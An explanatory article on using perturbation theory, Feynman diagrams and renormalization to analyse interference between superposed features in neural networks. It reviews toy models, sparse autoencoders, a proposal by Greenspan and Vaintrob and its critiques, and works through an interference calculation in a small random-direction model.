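# Using Feynman-diagram methods to track interference between features in superposition

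## Superposition, interference and perturbation expansions

Neural networks appear to store more properties of their inputs than they have dimensions, so the stored properties overlap and interfere with one another. Since 2024 a small number of researchers, writing largely on alignment forums, have suggested calculating this interference with a method from physics. The method starts from an exactly solvable problem, adds corrections in order of size, and tracks them with small graphs called Feynman diagrams. The suggestion combines two fields with mostly separate readers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, and statistical field theory is the study of large collections of interacting random quantities. Statistical field theory shares its tools with particle physics, but it uses ordinary probabilities and involves no quantum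 effects.

### Features that share dimensions

A layer of width d turns each input into d numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, offer "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Write m for the number of features, fᵢ for the value of feature i on a given input, and wᵢ for its direction, a vector of length one. The activations are then the sum

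h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

Features are sparse when only a few of these values, say s, are nonzero on any one input. For example, most texts are not in French and do not mention a dog.

"Feature" has no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three. The first, any function of the input, would make a mixture such as "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, a property that humans can understand, excludes structure that nobody has understood yet. The paper uses the third as its working definition: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

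Superposition is the case m > d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the wᵢ must lean towards or away from one another. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with its direction:

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature contributes to the interference in proportion to its overlap wᵢ · wⱼ. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recover all the values to within a stated tolerance. Without the decoder condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even if nothing could be read from it.

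The typical overlap between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) contains the argument in this form. For d = 1,000 the typical overlap is about 0.03, which puts the vectors within two degrees of perpendicular. A feature with value 1 then makes an absent feature read as roughly ±0.03.

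A few pairs of directions overlap more than is typical. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) estimates that the largest of K random overlaps with a given direction is about √(2 ln K)/√d, which is 0.17 for a million directions in 1,000 dimensions. Because this maximum grows so slowly with K, the number of directions that fit within a fixed small overlap grows exponentially with d, which is why superposition is attractive.

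Arranging the features more carefully than at random would reduce their average overlap only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a bound that, in the notation used here, makes the total squared overlap of m unit vectors in d dimensions at least m(m − d)/d. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. Training can still affect which features overlap and with what sign.

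Training did this in the toy models of 2022. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs with m features, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The model compressed the inputs linearly into d dimensions with a matrix W, then reconstructed them by applying the transpose of W and adding an offset called the bias. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's assigned importance. One version of the model was purely linear, while the other also passed its output through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

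The linear version never used superposition. It kept the d most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were dense, but represented more of them as they became sparse. With five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found the two most important features on perpendicular axes in the dense case. At 80% sparsity, four features shared the two dimensions as antipodal pairs, each feature the exact negative of its partner. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. The arrangements changed abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues described as phase changes.

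Storing two features in one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. Let each feature be on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off, and store them as +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is on, h = 1 and the reading of the second is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. An error occurs only when both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.01 the ReLU decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the features are. More generally, Elhage and colleagues split the training error into terms by the number of features active at once. As S approaches 1, the terms with zero or one active feature dominate, and negative interference adds no error to the one-feature term. A negative bias can remove small positive interference too, but it also shrinks the true signal.

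A larger run, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, produced features that each took up a simple fraction of a dimension: 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that this tidy geometry may be partly peculiar to its set-up and calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later toy models support this caution. Shi and colleagues report that changing the objective or using correlated inputs produces large shared blocks, clusters or cycles instead. The size of the overlaps matters more for the physics analogy, and in these models the overlaps are not small. An antipodal pair has overlap −1, and a regular pentagon has overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81. The picture of many small, random overlaps comes from the geometry of wide layers, and the toy models provide no evidence for it.

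In a toy model, one can read the feature directions off the matrix W, but in a trained language model they are unknown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few dictionary entries at a time, in the hope that the entries will correspond to the network's own features.

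### Expanding an average in powers of λ

Perturbation theory is a way of getting approximate answers to a problem that is close to a solvable one. The smallest useful example has a single random variable x with a standard Gaussian distribution, that is, mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose one wants the average of exp(−λx⁴) for some positive number λ. At λ = 0 the answer is 1. For other values no elementary formula exists, but the exponential has a power series,

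exp(−λx⁴) = 1 − λx⁴ + λ²x⁸/2 − …,

and the average of each power of x is easy. The fourth power averages 3 and the eighth averages 105. Hence

average of exp(−λx⁴) = 1 − 3λ + (105/2)λ² − ….

The 3 counts the ways to pair up the four factors of x⁴. If we draw the factors as legs A, B, C and D, the pairings are: A with B and C with D, A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C. More generally, the average of a product of centred Gaussian variables is a sum over all ways of pairing the factors, where each pairing contributes the product of its pairs' averages. Physicists call this rule Wick's theorem. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (Helias and Dahmen, 2019) derives it from the fact that variances and covariances completely specify a centred Gaussian. Eight legs pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways.

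A Feynman diagram is a drawing of such a pairing. The diagram for the term in λ is a dot with four legs joined in pairs. All three pairings give the same shape, a figure of eight whose two loops meet at the dot. The dot, called the vertex, stands for the interaction −λx⁴ and contributes a factor −λ, where λ, the coupling, sets the strength of the interaction. Each line, called a propagator, stands for the average of the product of the two quantities at its ends in the solvable model. Here that is the average of x², which is 1. Multiplying these factors together and by the number of pairings gives −3λ.

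The term in λ² has two dots and eight legs, and its 105 pairings give drawings of three kinds. In 9 of them no line joins the two dots, so the drawing is two separate figures of eight. In 72, two lines join the dots and each dot also has one loop. In the other 24, all four lines run from one dot to the other. The two dots are interchangeable, so we divide by 2 and get (105/2)λ². Borcherds and Barnard, in *Lectures on Quantum Field Theory*, do the same calculation with λ/24 in place of λ, so their series begins 1 − λ/8. They also prove that the logarithm of the average can be computed from the connected drawings alone. For the series here, the logarithm begins −3λ + 48λ², because (72 + 24)/2 = 48.

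Whether the expansion is useful depends on the size of λ. The table gives the running total as terms are added, and the exact value from numerical integration.

| Terms kept | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ | 0.9700 | 0.700 |
| up to λ² | 0.9753 | 1.225 |
| up to λ³ | 0.9735 | −0.508 |
| up to λ⁴ | 0.9744 | 7.938 |
| exact | 0.9740 | 0.858 |

At λ = 0.01 the first correction is −0.03 and the second is +0.005, and including both gives the answer to about one part in a thousand. At λ = 0.1 the first correction is −0.3 and the second is +0.525, so the total exceeds 1, which is impossible for the average of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. The two corrections are equal in size at λ ≈ 0.057. A system is weakly interacting when it is below such a crossover, so that the solvable model plus a few corrections is close to the exact answer.

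Even for positive λ, the series does not converge. The number of pairings grows so fast that the terms eventually increase; at λ = 0.01 the seventh correction is the smallest. Chen (2026) explains in *A Convergent Kinetic-Term Perturbation Expansion for φ⁴ Theory* that the quartic term outweighs the Gaussian one at large enough x, however small λ is, so it cannot be treated as a small correction there. Physicists call such a series asymptotic and stop near the smallest term. By the rule in Borcherds and Barnard, converted to the present λ, that means stopping after about 1/(16λ) terms, which is roughly six for λ = 0.01 and fewer than one for λ = 0.1. The divergence is partly due to the choice of starting point, since the series converges for every positive λ when Chen keeps the quartic term exact and expands in the quadratic one.

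### Many variables, and detail left out

Here, a field is a collection of labeled random variables. The label may be a position in space or an index from 1 to N. Helias and Dahmen call the second case "the field theory of N numbers", and it needs no more mathematics than the single-variable case. The lines in a diagram now carry labels, and the propagator between i and j is the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ in the solvable model.

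Loops, the closed paths in a diagram, matter because each one requires a sum over every label it could carry. When (x₁² + … + x_N²)² replaces x⁴, with N independent standard Gaussians, the three pairings no longer count equally. One pairing closes each square on itself and leaves two loops, each of which can carry any of N labels, for a total of N². The other two pairings tie the squares together into one loop and give N each. The first correction is therefore −λ(N² + 2N), which returns to −3λ when N = 1. For N = 1,000 and λ = 0.01 it is about −10,000. A coupling that is weak for one variable can therefore be far too strong for a thousand, because the corrections must be small after summing over labels. (If x has variance σ², each line contributes σ² and the first correction for a single variable becomes −3λσ⁴, so variance also affects the size of the corrections.) The same problem applies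 to interference, where each overlap may be tiny while the number of features is large.

Dropping every diagram with a loop gives the simplest form of mean-field theory, in which each variable responds only to the average effect of the others. The loop diagrams restore the fluctuations that this leaves out. Random couplings add a complication. The overlaps between a trained network's features may look random, but they stay fixed while the inputs vary, which physicists call quenched disorder. For a particular network, averaging over inputs with the feature directions held fixed may give a different result from averaging over the directions as well.

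Renormalization absorbs discarded detail into the parameters of a coarser description. Suppose that x and y are both standard Gaussians and interact through a factor exp(−λx²y²), and that only x is of interest. Averaging over y leaves the factor 1/√(1 + 2λx²), whose logarithm begins −λx² + λ²x⁴. So x on its own behaves like a variable with a slightly narrower Gaussian (x²/2 has become x²/2 + λx²) and a weak quartic interaction that the original problem did not contain. The regulator is the rule that fixes what to discard, here y. In a field spread over continuous space, loops sum over fluctuations of every wavelength and the sums often diverge, so physicists impose a cutoff that excludes the shortest wavelengths. They then vary the couplings with the cutoff so that the individual terms of the series don't depend on it. Borcherds and Barnard stress that many cutoffs are possible and that the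 value of the calculation depends on the choice, although a matching change in the parameters can compensate for a change of cutoff. Wavelength gives physicists a natural order from fine to coarse, but the features of a network have no such order, so anyone who wants to renormalize them has to supply one.

### What an expansion for features has to specify

In the quartic example, the field was x, the small parameter was λ, and the prediction was an average that anyone can check by numerical integration. For a neural network, each of these is a choice. Choosing the fields is already awkward, because the obvious candidates, the feature values, are very far from Gaussian when features are sparse. Suppose a feature is 0 on 99% of inputs and ±1, with equal chances, on the rest. Its variance is 0.01, so the pairing rule predicts an average fourth power of 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003, but the true value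 is 0.01, about 33 times larger. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes that non-Gaussian statistics can add a contribution to the pairing rule from the fourth cumulant, the part of the fourth moment that pairs do not account for. For sparse features, this contribution is much larger than the pairing term. The errors are a more promising field than the features, because a sum of many small interference terms may be much closer to Gaussian than the features that produce it, but someone has to show this for the network in question.

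A perturbation expansion needs a small parameter and a quantity to predict. The small parameter could be the typical overlap, 1/√d, or the fraction of features active at once, s/m. These can differ greatly. In the toy models, an antipodal pair works well because its features are rarely active, even though their overlap is as large as possible. The predicted quantity could be the average error in reading one feature, the probability that an absent feature reads as present, or the change in a network's output. In each case, the series has to produce a number that a measurement could contradict.

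## The proposal to treat sparse features as interacting fields

In early 2025 Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob suggested that field theory might apply to the features that SAEs find. Both worked at PIBBSS, a research organisation since renamed Principles of Intelligence. The suggestion takes up only a sentence or two of *Renormalization Redux*, their post introducing physics methods to AI safety researchers, but Vaintrob went further in his replies to comments. In 2026 the two of them and ten co-authors published a much longer paper, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues' *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. By then the proposal had shifted from interference between pathways through a network to a search for descriptions of networks at several levels of detail.

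### Pathways and diagrams

When two particles collide and two come out, physicists cannot see what happened in between, so they add up diagrams for the possible intermediate interactions. Greenspan and Vaintrob compare these diagrams with the routes an input can take through a network's features to reach the same output. If 20 features are active in each of five layers, and each can influence every active feature in the next layer, an input has 20⁵ = 3.2 million routes. Some of their contributions add up and others cancel. In this analogy, renormalization would remove the irrelevant contributions and leave a coarser description made of the pathways that matter.

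The two sums have a similar form. In a network with only linear steps, the output is exactly a sum over routes, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. A diagram's value is also a product, with one factor for each line and vertex. But each vertex adds a factor of the coupling, so when the coupling is small, diagrams with more vertices contribute less. The 3.2 million routes all cross the same five layers, and nothing in the analogy makes one smaller than another. A perturbation expansion over routes would need a rule for which routes are small and by what factor.

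A commenter who works in computer science and "dabbles in physics" found another gap while discussing causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of a network. The tester replaces the activations that the explanation treats as unimportant with activations from other inputs, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. The commenter saw Feynman diagrams as a Taylor expansion in the strength of an interaction, and causal scrubbing as closely related. Suppose replacing one route raises the network's error by 0.1, replacing another raises it by 0.2, and replacing both raises it by 0.5. The extra 0.2 comes from the two routes together, and one could then add corrections for three routes at a time.

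Physicists can absorb such corrections into the parameters of their starting model. In the earlier example with two Gaussian variables, the starting model already had an x² term, and averaging over y changed its coefficient from 1/2 to 1/2 + λ. The commenter objected that causal scrubbing has no starting model, and so has no parameters that could absorb the corrections. The existing causal-scrubbing calculations were unreasonably complicated, but no one had produced one that failed to converge.

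The same commenter doubted that one can identify noise from inside a network. If a language model goes off on a tangent and then returns to its topic, the tangent changes the predicted words, so an analysis based on predictions would keep it even if it doesn't affect anything the user cares about. The thread contains no reply to this comment. The objection is a good one, because a pathway is only irrelevant with respect to some quantity, and the post does not specify one.

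### Local interactions between SAE features

Greenspan and Vaintrob describe a cautious hope and a bolder one, both under the label "wildly speculative research questions". In the limit of very wide networks, neurons stop interacting and the statistics become Gaussian. The cautious hope is that real networks are close enough to this limit that one or two corrections, in powers of depth divided by width, describe them well. The bolder hope is that networks are field theories even where no such expansion works. Studying "local interactions between SAE features" might lead to the right theory, and renormalization could then subtract the noise from destructive interference and leave only the features of interest.

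The suggestion about SAE features therefore belongs to the part of the proposal that does not use a small parameter. Treating the features as weakly interacting and expanding in diagrams requires combining the suggestion with the cautious hope, and the post does not explain how to do this.

Without some form of locality, the number of possible interactions is unmanageable. Among 10,000 features there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, and in a general theory each group could have its own coupling. If each feature interacted with only ten neighbours, there would be at most 1.2 million groups of a feature and three of its neighbours. In physics, distance in space usually decides which variables are neighbours. For features, one could use the overlap between their directions, how often they are active together, or the weights that connect them across layers, and each choice would give different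 neighbours. Greenspan and Vaintrob leave open what "local" should mean and whether to picture a network's fields as particles colliding in a detector or as spins fixed to a lattice.

The post also does not separate two meanings of "destructive interference". In the pathway picture, it means that two contributions to the output cancel. In the work on superposition, interference is the error that overlapping directions cause in reading or computing a feature. Cancellation can be part of a correct computation. For example, in a network that detects texts which mention a dog and are not in French, the French feature may have to cancel the dog feature, and subtracting that cancellation would break the computation. Overlap errors are a better candidate for noise, because the network would usually be more accurate without them.

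Greenspan and Vaintrob also hope that renormalization will reveal features as well as remove noise. The Standard Model of particle physics needs the Higgs field to give finite predictions, and they suggest that an important feature pathway might similarly keep noise from dominating a network.

### The missing regulator

A field theorist remarked in the comments that Greenspan and Vaintrob had discussed renormalization without naming a regulator. The commenter pointed out that physicists who impose a cutoff and adjust the couplings to compensate can usually justify the cutoff, for instance because the theory is only valid at low energies. The uncertainty about the discarded detail then ends up in the couplings, which experimenters have to measure anyway.

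The commenter asked what the regulator for interpretability is and what justifies it. The post mentions two ratios, 1/width and depth/width. These might be regulators, but they might also be the small parameters of an expansion, which is "a different thing entirely".

The thread contains two answers from the authors' side. The first was that in discrete systems, such as lattices, a coarse-graining rule replaces the regulator, and physicists have a lot of freedom in choosing it. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, the rule is to pass a distribution of activations through one layer of the network. The field theorist replied that a lattice is also a regulator. The second answer was that depth/width is one cutoff, the data distribution supplies another, and relating them will take more work.

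Neither answer gives a way to rank SAE features from fine to coarse. Width and depth are the same for every feature in a layer, and a rule that moves from layer to layer does not order the features within one. By 2026 the authors had moved closer to the field theorist's position. Greenspan and colleagues stress that width, learning rate and SAE size are not scales in their sense, because these settings only determine which regime a network is in. When they review the calculations for wide networks, they describe depth/width as the parameter that controls an expansion, which is the other reading the field theorist had offered.

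For SAE features, dictionary size is the closest thing to an adjustable scale. Greenspan and colleagues observe that a "scientist" feature can split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, learn coarse features in the small dictionaries and finer ones in the large. Greenspan and colleagues still expect the real scale to be more complicated than a single setting. Other obvious orderings conflict with one another. A feature that is rarely active but very strong would count as fine detail if ranked by frequency, but as coarse structure if ranked by strength.

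### A Gaussian remainder

Vaintrob's more specific ideas came in reply to a commenter who asked whether the approach assumes that the parts of a trained network remain fairly alike, as they are before training, with little of the specialisation found in living organisms. The commenter gave the example of having chemical data for every small cube of a tiger, with the cubes in scrambled order, and asked whether field theory could be used to learn about the tiger's tissues as well as its overall thermodynamics.

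Vaintrob replied that neither author thinks of AI systems as nearly Gaussian. A Gaussian model can capture only correlations, and he called it "a big accident" that Gaussian methods can learn MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He expects instead a hierarchy of descriptions, in which a theory like those in physics accounts for the difference between a simpler description and a more complicated one. Once a coarse interpretation captures everything that generalises, the finest layer of detail should be close to Gaussian. He said he was more optimistic about this picture than Greenspan was.

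People who explain a network in terms of discrete features usually report the reconstruction loss, a single number for the size of what the explanation misses. Vaintrob proposed that they at least model the missing part as a perturbative Gaussian, a Gaussian with small corrections. The error is then the field in the perturbation expansion. This avoids the difficulty that sparse feature values are far from Gaussian, but it still requires the errors to be close to Gaussian.

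The covariance of the missing part matters because errors of the same size can affect later components very differently. Suppose the missing part of a 1,000-dimensional activation has a total variance of 1. If that variance is spread equally across all directions, a later component that reads one direction receives noise with variance 0.001. If it all lies along that direction, the component receives noise with variance 1, even though the reconstruction loss is the same.

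One could test the recommendation by replacing the missing part with random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If the network's behaviour changes, the missing part contained structure that the Gaussian does not capture, and one would have to add higher cumulants and hope they are small. But the test would cover only the inputs used to compute the covariance. Greenspan and colleagues, including Vaintrob, later listed the failure of Gaussian noise assumptions when inputs change as a known worry in AI safety.

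### Impurities on a background

The other idea comes from solid-state physics. When physicists apply renormalization to a regular metal lattice, they get a new theory with its own particles, such as phonons, which are vibrations of the lattice. They could derive this theory's couplings from the underlying one, but measuring a few quantities is easier. The metal then serves as a background for impurities, which are atoms that do not fit the pattern. From far away, the impurities look like random noise. Near an impurity, physicists can get a more accurate description by treating the closest few as separate sources and averaging only over the distant ones.

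Vaintrob described the same move for neural networks as his "big hope". A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out a recognisable part of a computation. To interpret one behaviour, he would fully describe the few messy circuits that apply to it and represent all the others as a renormalized background, with corrections from other layers.

He gave no equations, but the picture could be applied to interference through the formula for reading a feature, in which every other active feature adds its value times its overlap. For example, 50 other features might be active with value 1 in a layer of width 1,000. One has an overlap of 0.5 with feature i, and the other 49 have the typical overlap of 0.03 with random signs. The strongly overlapping feature shifts the reading by 0.5, while the other 49 together add noise with a standard deviation of about √(49/1,000) = 0.22. It makes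 sense to track the strongly overlapping feature individually, since its effect is large and predictable, and to summarise the rest by a variance.

So far this is only a sum of a few known terms and some noise. To be renormalized, the background would also have to change the parameters of the circuits that one keeps, as averaging over y changed the coefficient of x². This could well happen in a nonlinear circuit. For example, noise at the input of a ReLU changes its average output, so the circuit would act as if it had a different bias. Vaintrob did not say how to calculate such changes, or how to decide which circuits are near, which in a metal can be determined from the positions of the impurities.

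In the same reply he wrote that "particles" should correspond to datapoints, at least in current work, and that the regular lattice corresponds to regular structure in the data. So his particles are not features either. This seems odd to someone who comes to the proposal from superposition, but it fits the calculations he had in mind.

### Calculations with datapoints

Vaintrob's *Reminders* (2025) explains where the datapoints come from. It is part of a series he wrote that January, which he described in the announcement, *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo*, as draft-quality writing that might contain mistakes.

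The calculation starts with a network whose weights θ are random. For a few fixed inputs, each choice of weights gives a set of outputs, so the distribution of the weights determines a joint distribution of the outputs:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ,

where D stands for the inputs and their outputs. If some of the outputs are known, conditioning on them gives a prediction for a new input. One never has to work out which weights are likely, and Vaintrob describes this as cutting out the middle man.

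In a wide and suitably deep network, the calculation reduces to tracking a few averages from layer to layer. For a single input, these are the average squared length of its activation vector and the average fourth power of that length. For three inputs, they are three averages of squared lengths and six averages of products of two squared lengths. The number of averages does not depend on the width. Feynman diagrams make the algebra in this post much simpler, but the calculation can be done without them.

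Vaintrob's results average over weights with the inputs fixed, but studying interference in a trained network requires averaging over inputs with the weights fixed. His results also need the number of inputs to be very small compared with the width, whereas training uses a great many inputs. They describe small corrections to a Gaussian. He writes that extending them to large datasets with non-Gaussian regularities is ongoing work, and calls his own account of this extension "very vague".

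### From a roadmap to a specification

In March 2025 Greenspan published a roadmap for the research, which she had developed with Vaintrob and their colleague Lucas Teixeira. PIBBSS's *Renormalizing interpretability* collects the organisation's write-ups on the subject. The roadmap distinguishes implicit renormalization, which a network performs on information during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalization, which a researcher performs afterwards to make the network understandable. It describes SAEs as an early attempt at explicit renormalization.

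In the roadmap's main picture, a network starts from a coarse description of the data and adds structure. One reader objected that a network that turns an image into a label discards detail, so the data should be the fine-grained end of the process. The reply was that this is a valid description of inference, that training can run the other way, and that the answer depends on what one means by scale. Even the direction of the ordering therefore remains open for someone who wants to renormalize features.

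Greenspan and colleagues are more specific about what a successful method would have to do. The researcher supplies a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables with an error budget. An observable is a measurable quantity that the simplification should preserve, such as performance on a task or the output of a probe for unsafe behaviour, and the error budget is how much it may change. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their contribution to the observables, and a bound on the influence of whatever it discards. This partly answers the computer scientist's complaint, since the tangent in a language model's answer now counts as noise if it doesn't affect the chosen observable, but the researcher still has to choose suitable observables.

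They call the property behind the bound separation of scales. Write the activations as h = c + r, where c is the part that the coarse description keeps and r is the rest. For an observable X and a tolerance ε, the strict form of the property is that

|X(c + r) − X(c)| ≤ ε

for every r that could occur. Greenspan and colleagues think that a probabilistic version is reasonably achievable and describe the strict version as the ideal.

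For interference, a probabilistic bound and a worst-case guarantee differ greatly. Suppose 50 active features have value 1 and overlaps of size 1/√1,000. If the signs are random, the typical error is √(50/1,000), or about 0.22. If all the signs agree, the error is 50/√1,000, or about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. A probabilistic bound can treat the second case as extremely unlikely, but a worst-case guarantee requires proof that it cannot happen or does no harm. An adversary who chooses the inputs could search for this case.

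Greenspan and colleagues review one calculation that has all the parts the field theorist asked for. In it, Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2025) studied Gaussian processes, the models that certain networks become at infinite width. The features are modes, or patterns of variation across inputs, and each mode's eigenvalue is its variance before training. The ridge parameter is the assumed noise in the training targets. The model cannot learn a mode whose eigenvalue is far below the ridge parameter divided by the number of datapoints. Howard and colleagues average over these unlearnable modes a few at a time, and each step changes the ridge parameter slightly. They stop at the first mode that the model can learn.

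In this calculation, the eigenvalues order the modes, the amount of data justifies the cutoff, and the ridge parameter absorbs the corrections. The method can also predict the power-law decline in error on many real datasets. SAE features have no comparable eigenvalue, and Greenspan and colleagues leave the relationship between these features and such modes to future work.

### How coarse-graining could fail

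Greenspan and colleagues also give four possible explanations for cases where discarding small components damages an observable. The scale may not match the network's own hierarchy, the cutoff may not fit the resolution of the features, or the notion of relevance may not suit the computation. The fourth is a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour.

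The term comes from physics, where an irrelevant quantity is one that shrinks as the description gets coarser. Physicists can usually set such a quantity to zero. A standard exception is u in a magnet whose energy is rm² + um⁴, where m is the magnetisation and r is negative. The energy is lowest at m² = −r/(2u). For r = −1, this gives m² = 50 when u = 0.01 and m² = 500 when u = 0.001. At u = 0 the energy has no minimum, so u cannot be left out however small it becomes.

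Rare features in superposition could plausibly cause this kind of problem. A feature that is active on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average interference, so a method that ranks features by variance would discard it early. But if it triggers a harmful behaviour, it may be the feature a safety researcher most needs to keep. Greenspan and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose observables that would detect such a feature.

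The researchers do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory. They expect a rich analogy with physics, but not an exact correspondence. Physicists classify theories using fixed points, the descriptions that stop changing under further coarse-graining, and networks may have none. Quantities in a network also have no units, so the researchers do not know what should replace the rescaling of units that completes each renormalization step in physics. Guarantees that hold in idealised cases may also weaken in real ones.

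The paper discusses superposition mainly as a precedent. An appendix recounts how the toy models of 2022 led to SAEs in under a year, and proposes repeating this with a "toy model of renormalisation" followed by a general tool. The new toy model should address how features compose and coarsen, rather than how they interfere. The paper also calls for a definition of "feature" that does not require it to be a direction in activation space. These plans do not include the earlier hope of subtracting destructive interference. The recent work the paper lists concerns other parts of the agenda, including synthetic data with a known hierarchy, a scale based on how text is split into tokens, and SAEs that learn hierarchical features.

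### What the texts define

The action is the negative logarithm of a probability distribution, with constants dropped. In the quartic example, the action is x²/2 + λx⁴. The quadratic term gives the propagator, the quartic term gives the vertex, and λ is the coupling.

Greenspan and colleagues describe an action of this kind in an appendix, where they review a construction by Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2021). The action describes how a network's output, as a function of its input, varies across random choices of weights. In the infinite-width limit the action is quadratic. At finite width d, with independent weights, a term of degree r has a factor of 1/d^(r/2 − 1), so quartic terms have a factor of 1/d and sixth-degree terms 1/d². The propagator is the covariance between the outputs for two inputs. The higher-degree terms, which the appendix calls interactions, give the vertices, and their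 coefficients are the couplings. The appendix uses "feature" to mean an input or a mode of the covariance, neither of which is an SAE feature.

| | *Renormalization Redux* and its comments | *Reminders* | Greenspan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | left open; datapoints as "particles" | activations on a few inputs | network output as a function of the input |
| Action | none | none | yes, for outputs |
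| Propagator | none | second moments, not under that name | covariance of outputs |
| Coupling | 1/width, for neurons | none | coefficients of higher terms |
| Vertex | none | none | the higher terms, called "interactions" |
| Any of these for SAE features | no | no | no |

Vaintrob's Gaussian remainder comes closest to filling the last row. If the field is the part of an activation that the SAE features miss, the solvable model is a Gaussian with the measured covariance, which serves as the propagator. The fourth cumulants of the remainder would determine the first couplings. But measuring these quantities only describes the errors and doesn't predict them. A theory of interference would require calculating the covariance and the cumulants from the overlaps between features and how often the features are active.

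## A worked expansion of interference in a small model

If the feature directions are random, one can calculate the size and shape of the interference by hand. The illustrative example in this section uses standard methods and is not a published result. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) comes closest to it. That paper also takes random unit directions, reads features by inner products and applies a threshold of 1/2 to the readings.

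The model has m = 10,000 features, each with value 0 or 1, in a layer of width d = 1,000. On each input, s = 10 features chosen at random are active. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a random unit vector that stays fixed across inputs, and the overlap between features i and j is gᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ. The example leaves out the correlations between features that occur in trained networks.

### One reading

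As before, reading feature i gives

rᵢ = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢⱼ fⱼ.

Each overlap averages 0 and its square averages 1/d. If feature i is absent, ten overlaps contribute to the error. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add to s/d = 0.01, and the typical error is √(s/d) = 0.1. If feature i is active, only the other nine contribute, and the typical error is 0.095. The first error can make an absent feature look present and the second can hide an active one, so *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) bounds them separately.

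This calculation averaged over the directions, but a real network's directions are fixed. For one fixed set, the variance over inputs is about s/m times the sum of feature i's squared overlaps with the other 9,999 features. That sum is 10, give or take 0.14, so every feature has nearly the same error and the two kinds of averaging agree.

We draw the interference term as a single line from feature j to feature i. The line contributes a factor gᵢⱼ, and we sum over j. Lines here represent overlaps rather than the covariances of the quartic example, but the sums over labels work the same way.

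### Two readings without a nonlinearity

Suppose the network reads all 10,000 features, writes each reading back into the layer along its feature's direction, and reads again. The second reading of feature i is

(1 + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²) fᵢ + Σⱼ (2gᵢⱼ + Σₖ gᵢₖgₖⱼ) fⱼ,

where i, j and k are all different. The sum in the first bracket comes from paths that leave i, visit another feature j and return. As a drawing, each is a loop of two lines. A single loop contributes about 1/d = 0.001, but j can be any of the other 9,999 features, so together they contribute about m/d = 10. This is ten times the term that the expansion started from, even though the typical overlap is only 0.03. An expansion in powers of the overlap has therefore failed at second order.

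A more careful arrangement would not avoid this, since the lower bound on total squared overlap from Shi and colleagues keeps the average loop at m/d − 1 = 9 or more. The loop is also related to the fraction of a dimension assigned to each feature in the toy models. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this fraction in terms of the matrix of overlaps, and for unit vectors its formula reduces to 1/(1 + loop). This gives the familiar 1/2 for each feature in an antipodal pair, where the loop is 1, and about 1/11 for each feature in the present example.

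The loop multiplies every feature's value by nearly the same factor, about 11. The interference grows too. The sum over paths from j through k to i is made of random products but has a definite average, because projecting a vector onto each of m random directions and adding the projections gives roughly m/d times the original vector. So Σₖ gᵢₖgₖⱼ is about 10gᵢⱼ plus a random part of size 0.1, and the full coefficient of fⱼ is about 12gᵢⱼ plus that random part. With ten active features, the interference in the second reading is about 1.24.

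We can now divide every reading by 11 and treat this factor as part of the definition of a reading. This is a small example of renormalization, in which one factor absorbs thousands of paths. The division removes the large term and returns the signal to 1, but the interference remains. The error is now 1.24/11, or about 0.11, compared with 0.1 after the first reading.

The absorption is exact when the feature directions form a tight frame. Re-embedding then multiplies every activation vector by m/d, so the second reading is ten times the first and the relative error does not change. Random feature directions come close to this, but re-embedding stretches some directions in the layer by about 17 and others by only 5, which accounts for part of the extra error.

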